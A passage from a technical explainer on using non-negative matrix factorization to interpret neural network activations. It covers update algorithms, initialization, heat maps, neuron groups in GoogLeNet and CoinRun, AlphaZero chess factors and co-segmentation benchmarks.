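Once A is complete, the algorithm tries to minimize the squared error ‖A − HW‖². Finding the best H for a fixed W is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The same is true of finding the best W for a fixed H, but Lee and Seung (2001) point out in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that the problem is not convex in H and W together. For example, 1 can be written as a product hw with h = 2 and w = 0.5, or with h = 0.5 and w = 2. If the problem were convex, the point halfway between these two best solutions would also be a best solution, but that point is h = w = 1.25, whose product is 1.5625.

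Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that exact NMF is NP-hard when the number of factors can grow with the data. For any fixed number of factors, the exact problem can in theory be solved efficiently. Finding the best approximation is harder. Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that it is NP-hard with only two factors, even if the matrix contains only whole numbers of moderate size. A month earlier, Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof that this two-factor problem is NP-hard. With one factor, the singular value decomposition, a standard method, finds the best approximation quickly.

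These proofs concern the worst case, and a feature map may be much easier. But a user normally has no way to tell whether a run has reached the lowest possible error. The usual approach is to improve H with W fixed, then W with H fixed, and to repeat this until little changes. Lee and Seung did this by multiplication. Each coefficient changes according to

Hᵢⱼ ← Hᵢⱼ × (AWᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (HWWᵀ)ᵢⱼ,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. To get the number on top, multiply the activations at position i by the entries of direction j, channel by channel, and add up the products. This measures how strongly the pattern appears in the data. The number below is the same sum for the current reconstruction. If the pattern is stronger in the data than in the reconstruction, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows. The rule for the directions has the same form, with c standing for a channel:

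Wⱼ꜀ ← Wⱼ꜀ × (HᵀA)ⱼ꜀ / (HᵀHW)ⱼ꜀.

For example, suppose W is fixed with rows (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and one position has activations (4, 3, 3). Starting coefficients of (1, 1) give the reconstruction (2, 2, 3), with a squared error of 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The sums weighted by each row of W are 11 and 12 for the data, and 6 and 11 for the reconstruction. Multiplying each coefficient by the ratio of its two sums gives 11/6 ≈ 1.83 and 12/11 ≈ 1.09, and the squared error falls to about 0.19. A second update gives about (1.97, 1.03), close to the exact answer of (2, 1), with an error of about 0.01.

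The rule needs no step size and cannot produce a negative number, and Lee and Seung proved that it never increases the error. Repeated updates are not certain to reach a locally optimal factorization, although Lee and Seung wrote that they are. Gillis explains that an entry of zero stays at zero whatever the ratio is, even if a larger value would reduce the error. One remedy is to keep every entry above a tiny positive number, and another is to reset a zero to a small positive value whenever an increase would reduce the error.

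Hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS) avoids the problem. It moves one coefficient at a time to its best value while the others stay fixed. In the notation used here, the formula in *An Efficient Newton Algorithm for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2026) becomes

Hᵢⱼ ← max(0, Hᵢⱼ + [(AWᵀ)ᵢⱼ − (HWWᵀ)ᵢⱼ] / (WWᵀ)ⱼⱼ).

In the example, the first coefficient becomes 1 + (11 − 6)/5 = 2. The second is then already at its best value of 1, so a single pass finds the exact answer. HALS usually takes more than one pass, but here the second coefficient started at the right value. Still, *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) describes HALS as performing much better in practice than multiplicative updates.

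Both methods are fast because they compute WWᵀ, which is only k by k, before multiplying by H, and so avoid forming HW, which is as large as A. Most of the computation is then in AWᵀ, which takes about 3 billion multiplications for 6,000 images and five factors. HALS can reuse this result for several passes over the coefficients, each adding only about 1% to the computation. Multiplicative updates converge more slowly but suit graphics processors, which multiply large matrices quickly. Collins and colleagues used an older card, the NVIDIA Titan X, to factorize more than 6,000 images at once with k = 5, in less than a millisecond per image.

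### Starting values, scale and stopping

The algorithm needs initial values for H and W, which can affect the factorization it finds. Random numbers are the simplest choice. The other common choice, NNDSVD, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes A as a sum of terms, largest first, each a column of coefficients times a row of channel weights. As in PCA without subtracting the average, the later terms have mixed signs. NNDSVD uses the first term directly. It splits each later term into its positive entries and its negative entries with the signs reversed, and keeps the larger part.

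For the four positions of ears and trunks in the earlier example, (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3), the first starting direction is (0.73, 0.51, 0.46), a blend of both parts. The second term has the channel weights (−0.54, 0.01, 0.84). Keeping only its positive entries gives (0, 0.01, 0.84), which is close to the trunk's direction. These are reasonable starting directions, but the algorithm still has to remove the trunk from the first one.

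Bhusal and colleagues initialize the factorization with NNDSVD to make it faster and more stable. NNDSVD sets many entries to zero, and multiplicative updates can never change them, so those updates need a variant of NNDSVD that fills the zeros with small positive values. A fixed start also gives nearly the same result every time, but this is not evidence that a different start would lead to the same factors. It is worth running several random starts and keeping the result with the lowest error. How much the factors vary between runs is a separate test of their reliability.

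The size of the initial values also matters for HALS. With starting coefficients of (1, 20) at the position (4, 3, 3), the first update gives 1 + (11 − 25)/5 = −1.8, which the rule replaces with zero. If this happens at every position, the whole factor becomes zero. *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) explains that HALS is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, only if no factor becomes entirely zero. Scaling the starting matrices so that their product is about as large as A makes a zero factor less likely.

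The scale of each factor is arbitrary, so the coefficients of different factors are not comparable until the user rescales every direction to the same length, usually 1, and multiplies the coefficients to compensate. Akash and colleagues instead multiply the length of each column of H by the length of the matching row of W, then divide by the total over all factors. They call the result each concept's share of the reconstruction. In the ear and trunk example, the ear's share is 55% and the trunk's is 45%, whereas the columns of H alone would give 63% and 37%. The name is a little imprecise, since the lengths of overlapping factors don't add up to the length of the full reconstruction, and a factor with a large share may still have little effect on the network's decision.

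The easiest way to run the factorization is with *NMF* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. By default, it uses coordinate descent, the family of methods that includes HALS, and starts from NNDSVD with the zeros replaced by the average of the data. It stops when progress falls below a tolerance of 0.0001 or after 200 iterations. A run that uses all 200 may not have converged, so the iteration count is worth checking afterwards. It is also common to confuse the two matrices, because scikit-learn uses W for the coefficients and H for the directions, the opposite of the usage here.

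Scikit-learn is still maintained. In May 2026 its developers fixed its non-negative matrix factorization code to keep it working with an upcoming version of SciPy, which it depends on. Lucid, the software that accompanied *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, is harder to run today because its notebook for neuron groups uses Python 2 and TensorFlow 1. But the notebook's factorization step only calls scikit-learn, so a user can reproduce that step with current software.

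### Applying the directions to new images

Once W is known, the user can look for the same patterns in a new image without factorizing again. The image goes through the network to the same layer, with the same resizing and colour scaling as before. For each position with activations a, the task is then to find coefficients h that minimize

‖a − hW‖², with no entry of h below zero.

Finding the coefficients for fixed directions W is a non-negative least squares problem. Each position can be solved separately and has only k unknowns, so this is fast. The problem is convex, so the starting values don't affect the lowest error, and if the directions are linearly independent, there is exactly one best solution. For a very large set, the user can fit W on a random sample of rows and then compute the coefficients for the rest in the same way.

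For the earlier directions (2, 1, 0) for ear and (0, 1, 3) for trunk, and a position with activations (1, 0, 0), ordinary least squares allows negative values and gives coefficients of about (0.41, −0.04). It uses slightly too much ear, then subtracts a little trunk to reduce the surplus in the second channel. The non-negative solution, (0.4, 0), removes the negative amount of trunk and raises the squared error only from 0.18 to 0.20.

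Replacing the negative coefficient with zero would have given (0.41, 0), which is nearly right. This shortcut becomes less accurate as the directions overlap more. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the activations (0, 1), ordinary least squares gives the coefficients (−1, 1). Setting the −1 to zero gives (0, 1), with a squared error of 1, but the correct solution is (0, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Akash and colleagues use the shortcut as a starting point that further steps can improve.

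The result can mislead when a new image contains something the directions don't cover. Suppose only the second channel is active at a position, with activations (0, 5, 0). The best coefficients are about (0.92, 0.41), so the heat maps would show an ear and some trunk there. But the reconstruction leaves 73% of the squared activation unexplained, and the image may contain neither part at that position. To catch such cases, the user can display the reconstruction error at each position as a separate map.

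### From coefficients to heat maps

The entries in a column of H follow the order of the positions in A, and the user must keep that order when folding the column back into a grid for each image. Collins and colleagues enlarge the grid to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, which computes each pixel as a weighted average of the nearest grid cells. The enlarged grid looks smooth but has no more detail than the original 196 numbers.

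Collins and colleagues also tried to sharpen the maps with a conditional random field, which moves a region's borders towards edges in the photograph. For one factor on the elephant pictures, this raised the IoU with the hand-drawn outline of the whole animal from 65% to 76%. For the neck and torso of horses, it lowered the IoU from 54.8% to 53.2%. The sharper borders come from the picture's colours, so they are useful for cutting out objects but are not evidence that the network locates the parts so precisely.

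Displaying the maps also requires choosing a brightness scale. Akash and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. This makes faint patterns visible, but the brightest spot always looks strong, even in a picture where the part is missing. Lucid divides all the maps of an image by one number, the 99th percentile of their values, which preserves the differences between factors. Those differences are meaningful only if the factors' directions have the same length, and Lucid's notebook doesn't rescale the directions. When comparing pictures, it is safer to rescale the directions to equal length first and then use one brightness scale for the whole set.

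Measuring overlap with an outline requires a map in which every pixel is either on or off. Collins and colleagues turn on the pixels at or above the 75th percentile of a factor's values across all the pictures. A picture without the part can therefore have no pixels on, but about a quarter of all pixels in the set will be on for any factor, whatever the part's size. If a part covers 5% of the set's area, the IoU can be at most 5/25, or 20%, even if the factor is strongest exactly there. If it covers 60%, the limit is 25/60, or about 42%. If more than three quarters of a factor's values are zero, the 75th percentile is zero and the rule turns on every pixel, so the program should turn on only pixels with values above zero.

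CRAFT can't make its maps by folding H, because each row of H belongs to an entire crop. Fel and colleagues instead measure how each pixel influences a coefficient. One method covers parts of the picture and solves the least squares problem again each time. Another calculates how the coefficient would respond to a small change in each pixel. The coefficient comes from solving an optimization problem rather than from a formula, so they derive this response from the conditions that any best solution must meet, a technique called implicit differentiation. Scikit-learn doesn't return all the quantities this requires, so they wrote their own solver and started it from scikit-learn's result. The maps show where a change in the picture would affect the coefficient, which can differ from where the pattern is strongest.

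A heat map shows where a factor occurs, but a person usually needs several examples to recognize what it represents. CRAFT displays the crops with the highest coefficients for each factor. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts remain hard to name and that looking at these groups of crops can invite confirmation bias. The strongest examples also tend to look alike, so a factor may seem more uniform than it is. Including crops with moderate coefficients gives a fairer picture. If the top crops all show elephant ears but the moderate ones include leaves and umbrellas, "ear" is too narrow a name.

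## Grouping the neurons active in one image

A single image produces too many activations in a network's deep layers for a person to read. In GoogLeNet, the classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, the layer mixed4d outputs 103,488 numbers per image (14 × 14 × 528). They use "neuron" to mean one channel at one position, so each number is the activation of a different neuron.

The block can be divided by position, by channel or into single neurons, but all three work badly. Dividing it by position shows where in the picture the evidence for "Labrador retriever" lies, but the vector at each position mixes everything the network detects there. Dividing it by channel separates the detectors, but adding up each channel over the picture loses the locations. This shows that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the answer, but not where it was active. Single neurons preserve both kinds of information,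 but there are far too many of them. Even for channels, Olah and colleagues thought it would take hours to go through all those with a slight effect.

Much of this detail is redundant, because many channels and positions are active together and others are hardly active at all. Olah and colleagues therefore used NMF to combine neurons into a few groups, each of which is one factor. Multiplying a group's column of H by its row of W produces a block the size of the feature map, containing the group's share of every neuron's activation.

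### A dog, a cat and six groups

The notebook that accompanies Lucid applies the method to a photograph of a dog and a cat. It factorizes the activations of mixed4d with k = 6, using only the 196 positions in this picture. It then sorts the groups by where each is strongest, from left to right in the picture. A helper called ChannelReducer does the flattening and reshaping. Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, includes the same helper.

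Each group gets a heat map and an icon. The program makes the icon from the group's row of W alone, changing the pixels of a small image step by step until the activations in mixed4d match the group's direction as strongly as possible. The icon is a synthetic picture of what excites this mix of channels, not a crop of the photograph. Olah and colleagues preferred optimized images because real ones also show things that merely tend to accompany the pattern.

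The notebook also estimates how much each group raises or lowers the network's scores for two classes, a dog and a cat. The last column below is the dog estimate minus the cat estimate.

| Group, left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
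| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

The two leftmost groups support "Labrador retriever", while the two rightmost support "tiger cat" and lower the dog's score, as expected with the dog on the left and the cat on the right. Group 4 raises both scores about equally, so it has little effect on which is higher. Group 3 lowers the cat's score more than the dog's, so it favours the dog.

The network computes these scores just before converting them into probabilities, so the difference between two classes' scores determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the estimate for group 1 is right, that group alone multiplies the probability of "Labrador retriever" relative to "tiger cat" by about 70.

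### Where the effects come from

The estimates multiply activations by gradients. The gradient Gᵢ꜀ is the rate at which a class score rises when the activation of channel c at position i increases slightly. For group j, the estimated effect is

Eⱼ = Σᵢ Σ꜀ HᵢⱼWⱼ꜀Gᵢ꜀,

which adds up, over all neurons, the group's share of the activation times the gradient.

Suppose the activations at one position are (4, 3, 3), the sum of an ear's contribution, (4, 2, 0), and a trunk's, (0, 1, 3). Suppose also that the gradient of some class's score with respect to these activations is (0.5, −0.2, −0.1). The ear's effect on the score is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the trunk's is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. These add up to 1.1, which is also the dot product of the original activations and the gradient. The second channel lowers the score by 0.6 in total, and in the factorization 0.4 of that comes from the ear and 0.2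 from the trunk.

Unlike the coefficients in H, these effects don't depend on how the user scales the factors.

The gradient describes only small changes. Weakening group 1 by 1% should lower the Labrador score by about 0.04, but removing the whole group could switch rectified units in later layers on or off, so the score might not change by 3.75. The table also omits whatever the reconstruction misses. The squared error doesn't depend on the gradient, so a small leftover activation with a steep gradient can affect the score a lot. A user can check for this by multiplying A − HW by the gradient and showing the sum as a seventh entry.

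### Activations, gradients or attributions

The notebook factorizes activations, which is useful for finding what the network detected. Olah and colleagues suggest factorizing gradients to find what would change the network's behaviour, and attributions to find what caused that behaviour. An attribution is the share of an output that a method assigns to one neuron, such as the product of activation and gradient used above. One factorization can also balance these aims.

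The three choices can emphasize quite different channels. Suppose the activations at one position are (10, 1, 0) and the gradients are (0.01, 2, 3). The first channel might detect grass, which is plentiful but barely affects the score. A factorization of the activations would mostly fit that channel. The gradient is largest for the third channel, which is inactive here but would raise the score if it became active. The attributions are (0.1, 2, 0), so a factorization of them would mostly fit the second channel.

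Gradients and attributions refer to a particular output, so the user has to choose a class first, and the groups depend on that choice. They can also be negative, which NMF does not allow. Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, handled negative values by putting the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Attributions of (3, −1) become (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the same directions describe evidence for and against an outcome. They note that the parts could instead be placed side by side as extra channels, giving one row, (3, 0, 0, 1). A single factor could then combine evidence for the outcome from one channel with evidence against it from another.

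The later paper *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) does not require non-negativity. It describes one technique that finds the few dimensions of the activation space that carry the most relevance for a prediction, and another that divides the space into several such parts, all orthogonal to one another. In the paper's tests, the first technique preserved more relevance than three simplified versions of it, which is a good reason to use it for explaining a decision. However, requiring orthogonality is no more natural for parts of objects here than it is in PCA.

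### Making groups fit the next layer

Factorizing two layers separately gives two sets of groups that may be largely unrelated. For example, one group in the lower layer might cover all the fur in the picture, while the upper layer has separate groups for the dog's head and the cat's head. Olah and colleagues wanted the lower layer's groups to combine naturally into the upper layer's groups, to show how the network builds up its answer.

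The method widens the activation matrix before factorizing it. If the upper layer has N groups, the method computes each lower-layer neuron's attribution to each group, then splits the neuron's activation into N entries in proportion to the absolute values of those attributions. With six upper groups, a layer of 528 channels becomes a matrix with 3,168 columns. NMF factorizes this wider matrix, and adding up the N entries for each channel turns the result back into a factorization of the original activations.

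For example, suppose a fur channel has an activation of 4 on both the dog's head and the cat's head. The two entries in the original matrix are identical, so they do not help NMF separate the heads. Now suppose the attributions to the upper groups "dog head" and "cat head" are 3 and 1 on the dog's head, and 1 and 3 on the cat's head. The entries become (3, 1) and (1, 3), which a factorization can assign to two factors. Adding each factor's two entries back together gives both factors a weight of 4 on the fur channel, but they occur in different places. Two lower groups can therefore have the same icon but different heat maps.

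Olah and colleagues were not confident that this was the best way to define compatibility and thought a better one might replace it. One weakness is that the definition uses an absolute value, so it treats a neuron that strongly suppresses the "cat head" group the same as one that strongly supports it. A lower group can therefore contain neurons that have opposite effects on that group.

Later methods mostly find concepts in each layer first and then measure the links between them. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) does this for all the concepts of a class, without a predefined list. The paper states that no earlier approach could quantify how a concept spread over many channels affects a concept in another layer. This overlooks the 2018 work, which had already computed attributions to groups in a higher layer, though only for one image at a time. The Interlayer Concept Graph in *From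 Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) also has a small dictionary of concepts for each layer and measures how much each concept contributes to those in later layers. Because the two steps are separate, the factors found in one layer don't depend on the choices made for another.

### New groups for every picture

Olah and colleagues report no experiment to support their view that each image needs its own groups. The view is clearly right about the heat maps, which describe one picture, and about the directions when two pictures have quite different contents. For example, six directions fitted to a picture of a dog and a cat will describe a bed of flowers poorly. It is much less clear that two pictures of dogs need separate directions, and Collins and colleagues soon showed that related pictures can share them.

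For any given k, the best factorization of a single image's activations reproduces them at least as well as directions shared with other images, because the shared directions are also possible solutions for that image. A small k can therefore capture more of the activations, which matters when a person has to look at every group. The method also doesn't need a collection of images. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018), for example, describes using it on images of single cells to get a coarser overview than looking at one channel at a time.

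The drawback is that group 3 in one image has no connection with group 3 in the next, so a user must match directions between images before counting how often a pattern occurs or comparing its strength. Matching may fail, because NMF might give a dog's ears their own group in one image and combine them with the head in another. With only one image, NMF also has fewer positions where one part occurs without another, so it is more likely to put both in the same group.

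Olah and colleagues recognized that directions with the same meaning everywhere would help in comparing pictures or networks. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders to find such directions in the same network (also called InceptionV1). For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) sampled ten positions from each picture in the ImageNet training set and trained on 5 billion activations in all. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) includes a dictionary for mixed4d, the layer used in the notebook. The layer has parallel branches with different filter sizes, and neurons in the branch with 5 by 5 filters account for roughly 40 to 60% of the features for animal parts, a general result that six groups from one photograph could not support.

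### Obstacles and coins in a video game

The best-known applications of neuron groups to game-playing networks factorize the activations from many images together instead of one image at a time. Hilton and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. They passed a few thousand game screens through the network, stacked the activations of its third convolutional layer, and factorized them into 16 directions. Using the same directions for all screens makes sense because levels contain the same kinds of objects in different arrangements.

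The optimized icons failed, showing only clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues instead showed pieces of the game screens where each direction was most active, and labelled them by hand. The 16 directions included ones for a coin, a buzzsaw or platform, the left edge of a box and several kinds of wall. One direction responded both to coins and to something unrelated, a square in the top left corner that displays the player's speed. The researchers discovered this by finding the strongest example for each place on the screen.

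They then factorized attributions to the network's value function. This function estimates how likely the player is to finish the level, counting later rewards slightly less. Multiplying an activation by its gradient can give the wrong attribution when the output levels off. For example, if an activation a is 5 and the output is min(a, 1), the gradient is zero. The product is then zero too, even though a raised the output from 0 to 1. They used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values. In this example the average is 0.2, and multiplying it by 5 gives the correct contribution of 1.

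Factorizing the attributions with only four factors gave factors for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. Hilton and colleagues found these more relevant than the first four of the 16 activation factors, which were mostly walls and platform ends. The comparison is a little unfair, because NMF does not rank its factors, and coins and buzzsaws were among the other twelve. Factorizing the activations with k = 4 would be a better test. In both factorizations, most directions consisted almost entirely of one channel. The layer has only 32 channels, so NMF was mainly selecting channels here rather than finding mixtures of them.

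To test the factors, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights to make it ignore one direction. Without the buzzsaw direction, the network lost 12.76% of 10,000 levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the network used the direction to detect buzzsaws. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network lost 32.2% of levels to them, so it must also have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

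The factors were also much easier to interpret in networks trained on many levels. Two researchers judged eight factors in each network, with two networks for each number of levels. They found 70% to 96% of the factors interpretable in the networks trained on 100,000 levels, and 4% to 53% in those trained on 100. For one of the 100-level networks, the two researchers' figures were 53% and 9%. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative, partly because the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen.

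### Chess squares instead of image patches

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its network processes the board as an 8 by 8 image. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) mainly tested whether the network represents concepts that chess players already know, such as the king being in check. They added NMF as a first step towards finding concepts without choosing them beforehand. They stacked the activations for 10,000 boards into A, with one row for each square of each board, and computed 36 factors for each of the network's 20 blocks.

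Some factors followed diagonal moves, and one corresponded to a count of the opponent's pieces, but most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. Known chess concepts also explained little about what the later blocks do, because most became easier to read from the activations only up to about the tenth block. The unexplained factors could be unfamiliar chess ideas or mixtures that correspond to no idea, and factorization alone is not enough to tell which.

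Recent work on chess networks has turned to much larger sparse dictionaries. *Chessformer* (2026) describes 8,192 features from a transcoder, a model trained to imitate a network's layers using only a few features at a time, and links each feature's activity to particular squares. The paper shows the first 20 features from each layer, which gives a fairer impression than a hand-picked selection because their order is arbitrary. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies sparse decomposition to the Leela chess engine.

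### How far to trust the displays

Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative. The icons are useful only if a neuron means roughly the same thing across pictures and the optimized image shows that meaning. They had checked this for many neurons in GoogLeNet, but "poly-semantic" neurons were exceptions.

Olah and colleagues were also unsure about attribution. If an output is the product of two activations, increasing them one after the other gives all the credit to whichever is increased second. They did not consider this a problem between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attributions from high-level features to the output are fairly consistent. The numbers for the dog and the cat are less certain for this reason, because several layers separate mixed4d from the class scores.

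An accurate measurement of a factor's effect can still mislead readers about what a network is pursuing. In CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues had found a coin factor that raised the value function, which suggested that the player was after the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) moved the coins to random places. Their own network and the one Hilton and colleagues had published both mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had always been at the end during training, so a network could reach it by heading there, without learning to seek the coin itself.

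When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the factorization on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and several factors mixed coins with buzzsaws or ground. Hilton commented on their article that they had used the altered levels both to find the directions and to compute the attributions. The coin direction might still have had some effect, but too little for NMF to give it a factor. Finding the directions on the original levels and keeping them fixed for the altered ones would show whether it did. Hilton also warned that a factor's strongest examples can exaggerate a small part of what it responds to. In the CoinRun display, every example for one factor contained a buzzsaw, yet during play the factor was often active on platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

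## Finding the same parts and objects across many images

Deep feature factorization factorizes all the images together with one set of directions, so there is no need to match groups from one image to the next. If the second factor marks the head in one elephant photograph, it will also mark heads in the others, provided the network responds to them similarly.

Stacking the pictures also affects which patterns NMF finds. Suppose only one factor is left for two patterns. A trunk covers 5 positions in each of 20 pictures, with a squared activation of 10 at each position. A lamp post covers 10 positions in just one of those pictures, with a squared activation of 9 at each. When that picture is factorized alone, omitting the trunk adds 50 to the squared error and omitting the lamp post adds 90, so the lamp post gets the factor. When all 20 are factorized together, omitting the trunk adds 1,000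 and omitting the lamp post still adds only 90, so the trunk gets the factor. A pattern doesn't have to occur in every picture to get a factor, though. When Collins and colleagues factorized pictures of motorbikes, one factor marked people, who appear in 60% of the pictures.

### Tasks and scoring

Collins and colleagues tested the heat maps on three standard computer vision tasks. Object co-segmentation marks the pixels of the object that a set of pictures has in common. Part co-segmentation divides that object into parts and labels each part the same way in every picture. Co-localization only requires a box around the common object. The researchers used k = 1 for whole objects and larger values for parts. They call the method weakly supervised because the network learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, although the factorization itself uses no labels.

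To turn a factor into regions, they apply the 75th-percentile threshold to its enlarged heat maps, in some versions after refining the maps with a conditional random field (CRF). They then compute the factor's coverage of each annotated part, which is the share of the part's pixels that lie inside the factor's regions. They label the factor with every part that has a coverage above 50%. The factor's score is the IoU between its regions and all those parts combined, pooled over the whole set of images.

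This labelling rule makes it easier for a factor to score well. Suppose a factor's regions contain 100 pixels, and 40 of them lie on a head of 50 pixels. The coverage is 80% and the IoU is 40/110, or 36%. Suppose another 12 of the 100 lie on a neck of 20 pixels, so the neck also passes. The overlap grows by 12 pixels and the combined area by only 8, which raises the IoU to 52/118, or 44%. Adding a part with more than half its pixels covered always raises the score. The IoU therefore measures how well a factor matches the labels that fit it best, which is an easier test than matching a part chosen beforehand.

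### Whole objects and parts in five photo sets

The iCoseg collection has 38 sets of photographs. Each set comes from a single occasion and includes outlines of the common object. Collins and colleagues chose five sets of 5 to 41 pictures and drew their own outlines of the parts. For whole objects, they compared their method with a supervised method by Vicente and colleagues and with unsupervised methods by Rubio and colleagues and by Rubinstein and colleagues. The table gives the IoU in percent.

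| Method | Elephants | Taj Mahal | Pyramids | Gymnastics | Statue of Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente | 43 | 91 | – | – | 94 |
| Rubio | 75 | 89 | – | – | 92 |
| Rubinstein | 63 | 48 | 57 | 94 | 70 |
| Factorization, k = 1 | 65 | 41 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| Factorization with CRF | 76 | 51 | 70 | 52 | 62 |

The refined factorization has the highest score on the elephants and the pyramids. It is 30 to 40 points behind both Vicente and Rubio on the Taj Mahal and the Statue of Liberty, and 42 points behind Rubinstein on the gymnast. Over the three sets with results for every method, it averages 63%, against 76% for Vicente and 85% for Rubio. Collins and colleagues describe their results as "comparable" with those of the other methods, but that is true only of the elephants and the pyramids.

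Part of the gap may come from the threshold. For a gymnast who fills 12% of the pictures, the threshold limits even a perfect map to an IoU of 48% before refinement. A threshold suited to the object's size might have worked better, but choosing one requires knowing that size.

The part scores were lower. With three factors per set, they ranged from 13% for the towers of the Taj Mahal to 55% for the pyramids, and averaged 32%. For the elephants, one factor matched the back and head (46%), one the torso (25%) and one the legs (21%). These numbers are hard to judge because no other results existed for the same outlines.

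Collins and colleagues found it interesting that the method divided up the Taj Mahal and the pyramids, since neither is an ImageNet class. But ImageNet does have classes for domes, mosques, palaces and Arabian camels. The network had therefore learned to recognize much of what these pictures contain, which makes the result weaker evidence of generalization than it seems.

### Boxes around objects

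PASCAL VOC 2007 is a harder test. It has 20 classes of 69 to 2,008 pictures each, and many pictures show several kinds of objects. Collins and colleagues factorized each class with k = 1 and drew a box around the largest connected region in each picture. A box is correct if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.5, and CorLoc is the percentage of correct boxes.

The average over the classes was 42.87, or 43.51 with the CRF. The best earlier method, by Le and colleagues, also used a network's activations and reached 41.97. It applied k-means to each channel's maximum over the picture to group the most active channels. This gives a single heat map, so the method does not find parts.

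A lead of about one point is small, and inconsistent across classes. Without the CRF, the factorization did better than the method of Le and colleagues on 8 classes, worse on 11, and tied on one. It was 22 points ahead on dogs, 20 on dining tables and 14 on cows, and without these three classes it would have been behind on average. It was 13 points behind on both cars and bicycles. The good result for dogs may be partly due to ImageNet, which has over a hundred dog breed classes.

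Drawing one box around one region also causes errors that have little to do with the factor. If two sheep stand side by side, their regions can merge, and the box may be too wide for either animal.

### Cow heads and horse heads

For parts, Collins and colleagues used PASCAL-Parts, which adds part outlines to a later edition of the same collection. They set k = 3 and compared their method with three supervised methods on pictures of cows and horses. A person looked at the heat maps for five of the roughly 140 pictures and then named the factors, so the labels didn't come from the outlines used for scoring. The strongest competitor was a compositional model, which makes explicit assumptions about the size, hierarchy and symmetry of parts. The table gives the average IoU in percent.

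| Part | Factorization | With CRF | Compositional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, head | 40.53 | 45.20 | 41.55 |
| Cow, neck and torso | 59.48 | 58.87 | 60.98 |
| Cow, leg | 21.57 | 24.60 | 30.98 |
| Horse, head | 28.85 | 31.05 | 47.21 |
| Horse, neck and torso | 54.77 | 53.18 | 66.74 |
| Horse, leg | 28.94 | 28.81 | 38.18 |

The results for cows are impressive for a method that never sees a part label. Even without the CRF, the factorization beat the two simpler supervised methods on all three cow parts. It did much worse on horses, where it beat them only on the legs. Two classes are too few to tell which result is typical. Collins and colleagues also show heat maps for six classes, with four successes and one failure for each, but they chose these examples, so the ratio is not a success rate.

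### When a good factor scores badly

One factor consistently marked the wheels of aeroplanes, yet its IoU was only 2%. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the coarse heat map, in which a single cell covers about 0.5% of the picture and can be larger than a wheel. But the threshold matters at least as much, since it limits the IoU to 2% for wheels that take up 0.5% of the pixels. The score is therefore almost useless for deciding whether the factor found the wheels.

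The annotation can also be too coarse. The motorbike factors that split the wheels into tops and bottoms scored about 30% each against outlines of whole wheels. A region that matched the top half exactly would score only 50%, and it wouldn't receive the label "wheel" because it wouldn't cover more than half of the wheel. This split is unlikely to be an accident of NMF. In *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Feature Alignment*, Guo, Bai and colleagues (2020) clustered the activations of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, and found separate clusters for the centre, top, bottom, front and back of bicycle wheels.

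Some factors mark things that nobody annotated. When the method used four factors, one marked the gymnast's beam. The outlines had no label for a beam, so this is probably the factor listed in the results as "background", with an IoU of 14%.

The failures with k = 1 are different because the factor itself may be the wrong one. Collins and colleagues warn that a single factor can mark the background instead of the object. The factor follows the direction that accounts for the most squared activation, whatever that direction represents. Suppose grass gives the activations (0, 1) and an elephant gives (2, 0), so each elephant position contributes 4 to the squared activation and each grass position contributes 1. If the elephant covers 46 of the 196 positions, it contributes 184 and the grass 150, so the factor marks the elephant. If the elephant is further away and covers only 30 positions,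 it contributes 120 and the grass 166, so the factor marks the grass, even though the network distinguishes the two equally well in both pictures.

A single factor can also mark only the part of an object that produces the strongest response. For motorbikes, the factor's only label was "wheel", and for cats it matched the head and neck.

### Comparisons with trained segmentation methods

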